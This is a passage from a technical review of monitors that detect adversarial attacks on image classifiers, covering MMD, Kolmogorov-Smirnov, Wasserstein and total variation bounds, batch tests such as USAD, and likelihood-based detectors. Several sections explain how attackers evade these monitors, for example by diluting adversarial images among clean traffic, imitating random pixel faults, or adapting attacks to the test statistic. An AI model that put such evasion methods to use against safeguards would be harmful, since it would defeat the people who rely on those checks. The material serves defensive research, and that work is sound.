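The result depends heavily on the altered pixels being spread evenly across the image. In Vargas and Su's experiments, successful attacks lay closer to the centre. If all alterations fell in the central 16 by 16 pixels, the largest possible gap would be 1/256, and the uncorrected test would need about 240,000 images instead of 3.9 million. If an attacker always used the same pixel, the gap at that position would be near 1, and the monitor would need only a few dozen images, even after the correction.

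### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares whole images, so it might detect changes that tests on single values miss. The natural scale $\sigma$ for its kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma}$, is the median squared distance between images. Under the assumptions in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), this median is about twice the sum of the variances. For CIFAR-10 that gives $\sigma \approx 386$, so two typical images are $\sqrt{386} \approx 19.7$ apart. An altered image is $\sqrt{3} \times 0.52 \approx 0.90$ from its original, less than 5 per cent of that distance.

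Take one picture and its 1,024 possible altered versions. The similarity between the picture and any altered version is $e^{-s}$, with $s = 0.90^2/386 \approx 0.0021$. Two versions altered at different positions differ from each other in two pixels, so their similarity is $e^{-2s}$. Putting these values into the formula for MMD gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = (1-e^{-s})^2 + \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1024} \approx 0.0000086.$$

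This is the squared distance for a single picture. Averaging over all pictures cannot increase it, because MMD is the length of the average difference, and the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths. The MMD between clean and altered images is therefore at most 0.0029, out of a maximum of 1.41.

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives a formula we can use to check the bound, for the exact MMD between two Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means. If we treat the 3,072 values as independent Gaussians with equal variance and raise each mean by 0.0005, the MMD is 0.0012. Real images are not Gaussian and the attack changes more than the mean, but the bound does not look wildly loose.

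According to *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026), an MMD test with a kernel bounded by 1 can separate distributions whose MMD is on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of images per sample. Detecting a distance of 0.0029 would therefore take about 120,000 images per sample, up to a constant factor. Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests on at most 1,000 new images, because the computation needed to compare all pairs grows quickly with sample size. With 1,000 images, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about eleven times the largest shift that these alterations can cause.

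The assumption that position is independent of content matters more here than for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which only needs positions to be spread evenly over the whole batch. A real attacker picks the position to suit the picture. Without independence, the argument guarantees only $\mathrm{MMD}^2 \le 2(1-e^{-s})$, or an MMD of at most 0.065. A shift that large could be detectable with a few hundred images. Always altering the same pixel would produce an MMD fairly close to that limit, but altering sensitive positions that vary from picture to picture should produce one much nearer 0.0029.

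### Wasserstein distance and total variation

Two other distances give opposite answers to the question of whether the distribution is intact.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(p,q) = \inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|,$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing inputs $x$ from $p$ with inputs $y$ from $q$. One permitted pairing matches every clean image with its own altered version. The best pairing can't be worse than this one, so $W(p,q)$ is at most the average size of the change, which is 0.90 here. It is also at least as large as the shift in the mean image, about 0.03. Either way it is small beside the 19.7 that separates two typical photographs.

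We can infer little about what a sample would show from a bound on the true distance alone. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process* gives the smallest Wasserstein distance that a test can detect from $n$ samples as on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in one dimension and slightly larger in two. This distance grows quickly in higher dimensions, unless the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension.

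Total variation ignores how far anything has moved. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set $A$ of images:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \sup_A |p(A)-q(A)|.$$

If a detector raises an alarm on the images in $A$, this difference is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Total variation is therefore the largest difference that any single-image detector could achieve, even with unlimited knowledge and computing time.

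A one-pixel change can raise the total variation distance between the clean distribution $p$ and the altered distribution $q$ to its maximum of 1. This would happen if every altered image, and no clean image, contained a pixel far out of line with its neighbours, because the set of images with such a pixel would have probability 0 under $p$ and 1 under $q$. Even a tiny change could have this effect. If all values in the clean images were even, raising one value in each image by a single level would be enough. Real photographs contain stray bright dots, so the actual distance is presumably below 1.

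It cannot be close to 0, though. Let $A$ be the set of images that the classifier gets wrong. Its probability is the error rate, so total variation is at least as large as the rise in errors. Network in Network classified 87.70 per cent of clean images correctly, and the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set succeeded on 35.20 per cent of the correctly classified ones. An attacker who altered every image would raise the error rate by about 31 percentage points, which makes the total variation at least 0.31. (This assumes that the accuracy also holds for the slightly modified network in the second experiment.)

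So the same attack moves the input distribution by less than 5 per cent of the typical distance between images when measured by Wasserstein distance, but by at least 31 per cent of the maximum when measured by total variation. A monitor can exploit the large total variation only through a set $A$ that it can recognise without the correct labels.

### A local statistic

A more practical candidate for $A$ comes from comparing each pixel with its surroundings. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 101 and its eight neighbours have red values of 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 102 and 103. The median of the neighbours is 100.5, so the residual, the pixel's value minus that median, is 0.5. The attack changes the pixel's value to 234, which raises the residual to 133.5 but raises the average red value of the whole image by only 0.13 levels.

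The change leaves a single large residual, because one outlier among eight values barely moves a median and so the neighbouring pixels' residuals hardly change. To preserve that large residual, the monitor can summarise each image by its maximum residual. Averaging all 1,024 residuals would shrink the change by the same factor as before.

Edges and small highlights in clean images also produce large residuals, which limits how well this works. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest residual has a standard deviation of 0.15 across clean images and that the attack raises it by 0.2 on average. The formula used for brightness then gives a sample of about nine images instead of 0.9 million. If the attack raised it by only 0.05, the sample would be about 140. The attack is harder to detect in busy images. It is also harder to detect when the colour changes are smaller, as in the five-pixel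 variant by Su and colleagues, because an ordinary edge easily exceeds them. Defences use the same local contrast to remove altered pixels, as described in "Filters, pixel repair and training against sparse changes".

### Mixing altered images with clean ones

So far every image in the new sample has carried an altered pixel. An attacker is more likely to slip a few altered images into ordinary traffic. If the adversarial share is $r$ and $a$ is the distribution of altered images, the monitor receives inputs from the mixture

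$$q = (1-r)\,p + r\,a.$$

MMD is the length of the difference between two averages, and averages of a mixture combine in proportion. The clean part cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q) = r\,\mathrm{MMD}(p,a).$$

Random error in the estimate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ has to grow as $1/r^2$ to keep the ratio of signal to error the same. The shift in average brightness and the gap in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also fall in proportion to $r$, so they require the same increase in $n$. At a share of 5 per cent, all samples have to be 400 times as large as at $r = 1$.

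| Images needed per sample | All images altered | 5 per cent altered |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0.9 million | 360 million |
| One colour value, uncorrected | 3.9 million | 1.5 billion |
| MMD, order of magnitude | 0.12 million | 47 million |
| Largest local residual, illustrative | 9 | 3,500 |

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, derive the same law for two statistics computed from a classifier's internal features. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread in the two samples. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how the features of each image fluctuate under added random noise. For both statistics, halving the adversarial share requires roughly four times as many effective samples, where the effective number for $n$ reference images and $m$ new ones is $nm/(n+m)$. With 100 reference images and 1,000 new ones, this number is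 91. It stays below 100 however many new images the monitor collects, so a monitor with a small reference set gains little from collecting more traffic.

For VD, the signal also contains a term that depends on the mixture itself. Writing $V$ for the spread of the features, Zhou and colleagues show that

$$V_q = (1-r)\,V_p + r\,V_a + r(1-r)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,a).$$

The last term arises because a batch with two separate groups is more spread out than either group alone. If adversarial features are more widely spread than clean ones, this term strengthens the signal. If they are more tightly clustered, they reduce the batch's spread while the last term increases it, and the two effects could cancel at some share of adversarial inputs. The next section, "Tests of whether a batch of inputs has shifted", gives the measured power of these tests.

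The quadratic law holds when the monitor has to find a small excess above a noisy background, but some statistics might have almost no background. If a certain kind of residual never occurred in clean images and appeared in 90 per cent of altered ones, a single occurrence would justify an alarm. At an adversarial share of 1 per cent, a batch of about 180 images would contain at least one occurrence with 80 per cent probability, and the required batch size would grow only as $1/r$. A good single-image detector can avoid quadratic growth in this way, provided its false-alarm rate is far below the adversarial share.

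### The argument from harmless noise

Stray pixels also occur without an attacker, as in the Kaggle images or after a transmission error, and most are harmless. Ideally, a monitor would ignore the harmless ones and still raise an alarm when someone has changed a pixel on purpose.

Suppose a fault gives a random pixel a random colour, and some of these alterations would change the classifier's answer on a given picture. An attacker can try random one-pixel alterations on a private copy of the classifier and keep one that changes the answer. A fault could have produced the same image. If the sensitive pixels vary enough from picture to picture, the attacker can also match the distribution of the faults' positions and colours across a batch.

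A monitor that measures only pixel statistics has no basis for distinguishing a one-pixel attack from a random one-pixel fault. If 200 of 10,000 images contain a random fault and 10 contain an attack, a perfect detector of stray pixels raises 210 alarms, 10 of them for attacks. Raising the threshold enough to ignore the faults would also cause the monitor to miss the attacks.

Part of this argument is a theorem that holds for every monitor. Let $h(A)$ be the probability that a faulty version of the picture triggers an alarm, and $a(A)$ the same probability for an image from the attacker's random search. Since a share $s$ of the faulty images are exactly the images the attacker could send, $h(A)$ is at least $s\,a(A)$, and so

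$$a(A) \le \frac{h(A)}{s}.$$

The random-search results suggest that $s$ may be around 0.7 per cent for the more sensitive half of the noisy images on AllConv. At that value, a monitor that raises an alarm on only one faulty image in 1,000 can detect at most 14 per cent of the attacks on such an image.

Under the bound, a monitor that raises alarms on 0.7 per cent of faulty images could still in principle detect every attack, as long as those are the images in which the fault changes the classifier's answer. It was a mistake to call those faults harmless, because they are accidents with the same result as an attack. On AllConv, random search caused errors with higher average confidence than differential evolution did (87.73 per cent against 79.40 per cent), though Su and colleagues kept the most confident of 100 random attempts.

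Pixel statistics alone do not show which alterations change the answer, because that depends on the classifier. They may contain a hint, since sensitive positions lie nearer the centre. Physical faults often leave a hint too. A dead camera pixel, for example, stays in the same place from one picture to the next, so a test on single positions can easily detect it. The argument from harmless noise is strongest when faults occur at random positions and the monitor uses no information about the model.

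### Monitors that consult the model

A monitor with access to the classifier can check whether a suspicious pixel matters. It replaces the pixel with the median of its neighbours, runs the classifier again, and raises an alarm only if the answer changes. In the example with 210 stray pixels, it would flag the 10 attacks and the one or two faults that had changed the answer by accident, assuming that the repair always restores the original answer. The check requires one extra run per suspicious pixel. It can still raise a false alarm on real details, such as the eye of a distant bird, and an attacker who knows about it can look for changes that still fool the classifier after the repair.

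Monitors on internal features use the model less directly. Zhou and colleagues tested whether their monitor can tell a benign shift from an attack. The benign shift was CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of clean images, and the attack was PGD with changes of up to 4/255 per value. Using a ResNet-18 classifier, they compared batches of 50 images with 100 reference images. At the 5 per cent level, VD raised an alarm on 9.75 per cent of the benign batches and PCD on 7.77 per cent, so the monitor responded to the new images. Both detected all the attacked batches.

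The attack produced much larger values than the benign shift, so a higher threshold could largely separate the two. When Zhou and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of benign batches caused an alarm, VD detected 99.93 per cent of the attacked batches and PCD detected 99.57 per cent.

The experiment differs from the faulty-pixel problem in that every image in the attacked batches was adversarial, the attack could change every pixel a little, and the benign shift consisted of new photographs. In separate tests of sparse attacks, Zhou and colleagues altered at least ten pixels per image. A random bad pixel may also disturb the features more than a new photograph does. Since failed one-pixel attacks can disturb the network as strongly as successful ones, a feature monitor that measures only the size of the disturbance would raise false alarms on harmless faults.

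## Tests of whether a batch of inputs has shifted

Batch monitors' detection rates on real attacks vary widely between experiments. With ten images in the batch, one test detected adversarial inputs in 3 per cent of runs and another in every run. The two experiments differed in the attack, the share of adversarial images, and what the monitor computed from each image.

### Stronger attacks and smaller changes

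In 2017 Grosse and colleagues proposed using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to decide whether a batch contains adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this method and nine others and reported that they could evade all ten. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows its type and training procedure, and one who also knows its parameters. Six of the methods were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against the first attacker. Carlini and Wagner also pointed out that some of the original evaluations relied on weaker attacks, such as FGSM.

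The choice of attack strongly affects how large the MMD on raw pixels can be. The previous section gave the bound $\mathrm{MMD}^2 \le 2(1-e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the squared Euclidean length of the change divided by the kernel scale, which is about 386 for CIFAR-10. FGSM with a limit of 8/255 makes a change of length up to 1.74, so the MMD is at most 0.125. Attacks that minimise this length can make far smaller changes. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a Carlini-Wagner attack changed CIFAR-10 images by only 0.072 on average, which limits the MMD to about 0.005.

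A test on raw pixels needs on the order of $1/\mathrm{MMD}^2$ images to detect an attack, where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy. Up to a constant factor, the minimum is about 64 images for FGSM and 37,000 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the test could detect FGSM in a modest batch and have almost no power against Carlini-Wagner in a batch of the same size. A typical one-pixel change has a length of about 0.90, which is between the lengths of the changes those two attacks make.

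### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues used FGSM to turn 10, 50 or 100 per cent of a sample into adversarial examples. They compared between 10 and 10,000 of these images with clean ones, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also tried eight ways of representing an image:

- the raw pixels
- 32 principal components
- 32 random projections
- the 32 numbers from a trained autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images
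- the 32 numbers from an untrained autoencoder
- the classifier's softmax outputs
- the predicted class alone
- the output of a second classifier trained to separate old images from new ones

Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests worked best on the softmax outputs, while MMD worked best on the untrained autoencoder's representations.

| Images in the batch | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, softmax outputs | MMD, untrained autoencoder |
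|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 3% |
| 20 | 27% | 20% |
| 50 | 40% | 27% |
| 100 | 43% | 27% |
| 200 | 53% | 33% |
| 500 | 77% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 90% | not run |

These rates appear to combine all three shares of adversarial images, because two datasets, three shares and five random splits make 30 runs, and every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/30. If so, the softmax test detected the attack in 25 of 30 runs with 1,000 images. At most 20 of those detections can have come from the two larger shares, so at least 5 came from the 10 runs in which only 10 per cent of the images were adversarial. With 10,000 images, the test detected the attack in at least 7 of the 10 runs with that share.

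A shortage of adversarial examples cannot explain all of MMD's failures. MMD detected the shift in only 12 of 30 runs with 1,000 images, so it missed at least 8 of the 20 batches in which half or all of the images were adversarial.

Rabanser and colleagues report how the share of images affected changes detection only for all ten kinds of shift together, including noise, rotation and missing classes. With 1,000 images, the softmax test detected 54 per cent of shifts when a tenth of the images were affected and 84 per cent when all of them were. They suggest that outlier detection may work better for the smaller share.

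Detection also depended heavily on the representation tested. With batches of 50, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected 47 per cent of all shifts using softmax outputs and 26 per cent using raw pixels. A test on the predicted class alone detected 12 per cent. That test can detect only a change in how often each class is predicted, and an attack that turns as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats leaves those counts unchanged.

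One-pixel attacks may be much easier to detect in softmax outputs than in pixels, because a successful attack has to change the outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier gives almost all its probability to one class for a clean image, but splits it between the true class and a wrong one after the attack. With ten equally common classes, the attack raises the share of images for which each output is clearly above zero from 10 to 20 per cent. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, corrected for ten outputs, can detect this gap of 0.1 with about 600 images per sample, compared with an estimated 12 million for raw pixel values. An attacker who finds images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence would remove most of this signal.

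### False alarms and larger samples

A two-sample test can also detect a shift unrelated to an attack. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between MNIST's official training and test images, which should come from the same distribution. The difference did not harm the classifier. Many of the most unusual test images showed the digit 6. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right on average, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$.

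*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD results from *Failing Loudly*. Its detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, so the original results do not seem to depend on details of one implementation.

They also ran a faster approximation of MMD that removes the original study's limit of 1,000 images for kernel tests. The approximation replaces each input $x$ with a few hundred random features $h(x)$, chosen so that $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ is close to the kernel $k(x,x')$. The test then needs only two averages:

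$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \bigl\|\,\overline{h(x)}-\overline{h(y)}\,\bigr\|^2.$$

The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of inputs rather than its square. A monitor could therefore process the 120,000 images estimated in the previous section for one-pixel changes, if it receives that many during the attack.

Pullu and colleagues tried this test on 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol, with artificial changes inserted. When the changes were strong, the test detected 80.4 per cent of the affected windows and raised false alarms on 3.2 per cent of the others. When the changes flipped only 0.29 to 0.57 per cent of the outcomes, it could not reliably tell changed windows from unchanged ones. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each column raised an alarm on every window, changed or not. Some columns contained values that behaved like identification numbers,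 and the way the researchers drew the reference and new samples made these values differ between them, a kind of false alarm that a larger sample does not prevent.

### Statistics computed from internal features

In 2021 Gao and colleagues introduced SAMMD, which applies MMD to the internal features of the classifier under attack instead of to the pixels. When Zhou and colleagues re-ran it on CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD with a limit of 4/255, it detected 83.2 per cent of batches of 50 but only 29.2 per cent of batches of 10. They concluded that MMD is poorly suited to the way adversarial features differ from clean ones, and built USAD from VD and PCD, the two statistics from the previous section.

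If $f(x)$ is the list of an image's features and $\ell$ is a Gaussian kernel, the spread of the clean distribution is

$$V_p = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x),f(x))]-\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x),f(x'))].$$

Every image has a similarity of 1 with itself, so $V_p$ is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images. VD is the squared difference between the spreads of the two distributions, $(V_p-V_q)^2$. If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.40 and pairs of new images have an average of 0.55, the spreads are 0.60 and 0.45, and VD is 0.0225. Adversarial features may be more tightly clustered or more widely spread than clean ones, and VD can increase in either case.

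Zhou and colleagues suggest that a change in spread need not affect the averages that MMD compares. For the Gaussian kernel they use, this cannot be right. Let $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ be the averages of the two distributions in the kernel's feature space, so that MMD is the distance between them. The average similarity of two clean images is $\|\mu_p\|^2$, and therefore

$$|V_p-V_q| = \bigl|\,\|\mu_q\|^2-\|\mu_p\|^2\,\bigr| \le 2\,\|\mu_q-\mu_p\| = 2\,\mathrm{MMD}(p,q).$$

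The inequality holds because neither average is longer than 1, and their lengths cannot differ by more than the distance between them. Whenever the spread changes, MMD with the same kernel is also above zero, so the advantage of VD must come from small samples. VD measures a single number, while an MMD estimate also picks up random variation in every other direction of the feature space. However, VD misses shifts that leave the spread unchanged, as can happen when features move from one class to another.

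For PCD, the monitor takes each image and

1. makes 200 copies and adds weak random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 1/255;
2. runs every copy through the classifier and records its features;
3. computes the covariance matrix of those features, which describes how strongly they fluctuate and in which directions.

The monitor then uses MMD to compare the covariance matrices of the new images with those of the reference images. The reasoning is that adversarial examples often lie near a boundary between two classes, where a little noise can change the features in ways that affect the answer.

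Zhou and colleagues checked that the two statistics detect different shifts, using a toy classifier with two inputs. When they spread the new points out but kept them equally far from the boundary, VD rose and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the points towards the boundary without changing their spread, PCD rose from 0 to 1.64 and VD hardly changed. USAD combines the two statistics, giving less weight to one that fluctuates a lot on clean batches, and sets its threshold with a permutation test.

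The extra passes through the network make USAD slower than VD. On CIFAR-10, comparing 50 new images with 50 reference images took 0.132 seconds for USAD and 0.016 seconds for VD. On larger photographs from ImageNet, USAD took 0.772 seconds. Both tests need access to the classifier's internal features, which the company running the model has but an outside auditor may not.

### Power in small batches

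The next table shows the fraction of batches that each test detected when every image came from the same PGD attack on a ResNet-18 classifier. MMD-DUAL, which combines MMD estimates from more than one kernel, was the strongest of the other tests in this comparison.

| Batch size | SAMMD | PCD | MMD-DUAL | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.752 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
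| 30 | 0.650 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 0.756 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SAMMD and VD use features from the same classifier, so comparing them isolates the effect of the statistic better than a comparison with *Failing Loudly* does. At a batch size of 10, changing the statistic raises power from 0.292 to 1.000.

USAD is also less powerful against smaller attacks. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the limit on attack size from 4/255 to 1/255, its power in batches of 50 fell to between 0.219 and 0.810, depending on the attack. The hardest attack to detect was a simple iterative relative of PGD, and the easiest was FGSM. On ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-50, USAD's power at 1/255 ranged from 0.135 to 0.748.

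VD's perfect scores also do not hold for every network. With a limit of 4/255 and batches of 50, it detected PGD on a wider network, WideResNet-28, only 32.1 per cent of the time, while USAD reached 95.9 per cent. On a vision transformer, USAD detected every batch from all five attacks, even at 1/255, but VD's power against FGSM peaked at 0.811 at a limit of 3/255. It fell to 0.643 at 8/255, so a stronger attack evidently does not always change the spread of the features more.

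Some numbers in the paper are hard to reconcile. It gives SAMMD's power against PGD on ResNet-18, in batches of 50 at 4/255, as 0.832 in two tables and 0.562 in another. PCD's power at 3/255 is 0.924 in one experiment and 0.313 in another, although the printed standard errors are only about 0.01. The second experiment used 100 reference images, but a larger reference set should raise power, so this probably doesn't explain the lower figure. The scores of two other tests, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, seem to be swapped between two tables. The large differences between the methods probably still hold, but the second and third decimal places mean little.

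### When most of the batch is clean

All of those results are for batches supplied entirely by the attacker. Zhou and colleagues also mixed the same PGD images with clean ones in batches of 50.

| Adversarial share | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.828 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 80% | 0.620 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.344 | 0.356 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.196 | 0.142 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
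| 20% | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.778 | 0.350 |
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

When ten of the 50 images in a batch are adversarial (20 per cent), VD alone still detects most of these batches, but USAD detects only 35 per cent. PCD has almost no power at this share, so including it in USAD mostly adds noise. In a different experiment, adding MMD as a third component similarly reduced power from 0.769 to 0.611 at a limit of 1/255. The best combination depends on the attack and the share of adversarial images, neither of which is known in advance.

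In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues allowed PGD to change each value by up to 8/255, twice as much as before, and made a smaller share of each batch adversarial. The monitor always had 100 reference images. When 10 per cent of the inputs were adversarial, USAD detected 65.0 per cent of batches of 50 and 96.1 per cent of batches of 1,000. At a share of 5 per cent, it detected 15.0 and 39.6 per cent. At 2 per cent, the detection rate never exceeded 11.1 per cent, and at 1 per cent it never exceeded 8.9 per cent, little better than the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

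These figures fit the rule that halving the share requires four times as many effective samples. A batch of 50 with 100 reference images has an effective size of 33, so the monitor would need an effective size of about 133 to reach the same 65 per cent power at half the share. With 100 reference images, even a batch of 1,000 has a smaller effective size than that, and the measured power was well below 65 per cent.

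This changes the comparison with *Failing Loudly*, whose softmax test detected at least half of the batches of 1,000 in which 10 per cent of inputs were adversarial, while USAD detected 96.1 per cent. The two results come from different attacks and datasets, and the first is only a lower bound, so they are closer than the figures of 40 and 100 per cent for batches of 50 suggest.

Small batches also mean more tests and so more false alarms. At the 5 per cent level, a million clean images a day in batches of 50 would cause about 1,000 false alarms a day. A stricter level would reduce that number, but also the test's power. A level below about 1 per cent would also require more than the 100 permutations used in these experiments, because with 100 the smallest possible p-value is 1/101.

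The guarantee on false alarms also assumes that the images are drawn independently. Real traffic often violates this, for example when one customer uploads a hundred pictures of the same object. A permutation test can then detect a difference between the batch and the reference set even without an attack.

### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who searches on a private copy of a different network seems to gain little against USAD. Zhou and colleagues took features from ResNet-18 and tested images made for three other networks. USAD detected every batch of 50 images. SAMMD's power ranged from 0.193 to 0.792, so detection again depends on the choice of statistic as well as the use of internal features.

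Adaptive attacks, which take the monitor into account, had much more effect. Zhou and colleagues adapted PGD to each statistic in turn, again with a limit of 4/255.

| Power under attack | Ordinary PGD, batch of 10 | Adaptive PGD, batch of 10 | Adaptive PGD, batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.914 |
| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.614 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 |

VD is the best single statistic against an unaware attacker but the weakest against an informed one, where its power in batches of 10 falls from 1.000 to 0.186. PCD loses less power. Combining the statistics is clearly worthwhile against an informed attacker, although it reduced power when the attacker was unaware and most of the batch was clean.

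Based on these results, Zhou and colleagues describe USAD as robust to adaptive attacks, but in their appendix an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack reduced USAD's detection rate to 44.8 per cent and PCD's to 41.5 per cent in batches of 50. The average change from this attack was only 0.072, while PGD with a limit of 4/255 can change an image by up to 0.87, about twelve times as much. The Carlini-Wagner attack also ran for longer, so the 0.818 against PGD should not be read as the worst an informed attacker can do.

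In both adaptive experiments, every image in the batch was adversarial. An informed attacker can also hide a few such images among clean ones, which would presumably reduce the power further. If the attack halves the signal and the adversarial share also halves, the rule for mixtures implies that the monitor needs sixteen times as many effective samples.

### Sparse attacks and the missing one-pixel test

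The closest results to a one-pixel attack come from Sparse-PGD, which limits the number of pixels it changes. Zhou and colleagues let it change 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per CIFAR-10 image, and VD and USAD had a power of 1.000 or very close to it at every limit. An attack that changes only about 1 per cent of an image's pixels can therefore produce features that a batch test easily detects.

They also tested the monitor against a sparse attack on video, using 65 successful alterations of clips showing archery or someone applying eye make-up. The monitor compared 40 frames of each altered clip with clean frames and detected 81.5 per cent of the attacks, with no false alarms. This is weaker evidence about how it performs on independent images, because the frames of one clip resemble one another.

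None of these experiments altered only one pixel, and we cannot assume that the result for ten pixels holds for one. Another attack in the same set of tests limited the sum of all changes to an image instead of the number of pixels changed. As that limit fell from 30 to 10, PCD's power fell from 0.719 to 0.231, while VD's fell only to 0.977. If the limits refer to values between 0 and 1, as is usual, altering one pixel can add at most 3 to the sum, less than a third of the smallest limit. But VD and PCD depend on how the features change, and a successful one-pixel attack may change them a lot.

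There are two reasons to expect a feature test to detect one-pixel attacks. First, the search by Su and colleagues can stop once the classifier's confidence in the target class passes 50 per cent, so many of the altered images may lie near a class boundary, where PCD is most sensitive. Not all of them will, since the average confidence in the wrong class on AllConv was 79.40 per cent. Second, the attack succeeds only on some images, probably those that the classifier already found difficult. If so, the original images in a batch of successful attacks would already differ from ordinary traffic.

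On the other hand, the altered images may have features typical of the wrong class. If the attacker also keeps the mix of predicted classes close to normal, VD, PCD and MMD on the features could all have little to detect. An experiment to test which outcome occurs looks feasible. At the success rate Su and colleagues measured for Network in Network, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would yield about 3,000 one-pixel adversarial examples, enough for many batches of 50. The experiment should also run the same tests on the originals of those 3,000 images, to separate the effect of the pixel from the effect of choosing vulnerable pictures.

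## Detectors that judge one input at a time

Unlike a batch test, a single-input detector can stop a suspicious image before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. How well it detects a one-pixel change depends on what its score measures.

### The probability of the pixels

A density model learns from clean images how probable any given image is. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a neural network that works through an image row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image, called its likelihood:

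$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Their detector ranks a new image by likelihood among $N$ training images. If $T$ of them have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. With 50,000 training images and $T = 499$, the p-value is 0.01, low enough to raise an alarm at the usual 5 per cent level. The detector needs neither examples of attacks nor access to the classifier.

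Song and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 images in which each value could change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The attacks were FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest boundary between classes), and an iterative relative of PGD. All four lowered the likelihood. The p-values worked best against the attacks that made larger changes and less well against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, but the classifier still recognised 87 per cent of the noisy images, compared with 92 per cent of the clean ones. A low likelihood therefore suggests that pixels have been disturbed, but the classifier may still be right.

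None of these attacks limits the number of pixels it changes. Song and colleagues write that they can detect images that differ from clean ones "by only a few pixel values", but in context this must mean small changes in value, not changes to a few pixels.

A density model can assign high likelihoods to images unlike its training data, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, another density model, on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a more probable image. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN averaged 2.389. Glow therefore assigned much higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, although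 its training data contained no house numbers. PixelCNNs and a third type of density model gave the same result. The p-value test raises an alarm only for low likelihoods, so it would accept most of the house numbers.

Simple images tend to score well because their pixels are easy to predict. In *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021), images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all and random pixels the lowest. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the effect to the structure of flows, the family of models to which Glow belongs. A flow turns an image into random noise through a series of reversible steps. Each step leaves some of the values, $x_{\mathrm{id}}$, unchanged and uses them to transform the rest:

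$$x_{\mathrm{change}} \leftarrow \bigl(x_{\mathrm{change}} + t(x_{\mathrm{id}})\bigr)\, e^{s(x_{\mathrm{id}})}.$$

The likelihood rises with $s$, but a large $s$ also magnifies what is left inside the bracket, which lowers it. The likelihood is therefore highest when $-t$ closely predicts the values the model is about to transform. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows make these predictions largely from neighbouring pixels, and that this works as well on handwritten digits as on the pictures of clothing used for training. The content of the image therefore has little influence on the likelihood.

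At first sight this favours the detection of one-pixel attacks, because neighbours predict a stray bright dot badly. But the likelihood combines 3,072 predictions, and the altered pixel accounts for only three of them. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) explains that PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, describes each value by a mixture of bell-shaped logistic curves, whose centres are the model's best guesses and whose widths reflect its uncertainty. For a single curve of width $b$, a value that lies $d$ levels from the centre costs about

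$$1.44\,\frac{d}{b} - 2$$

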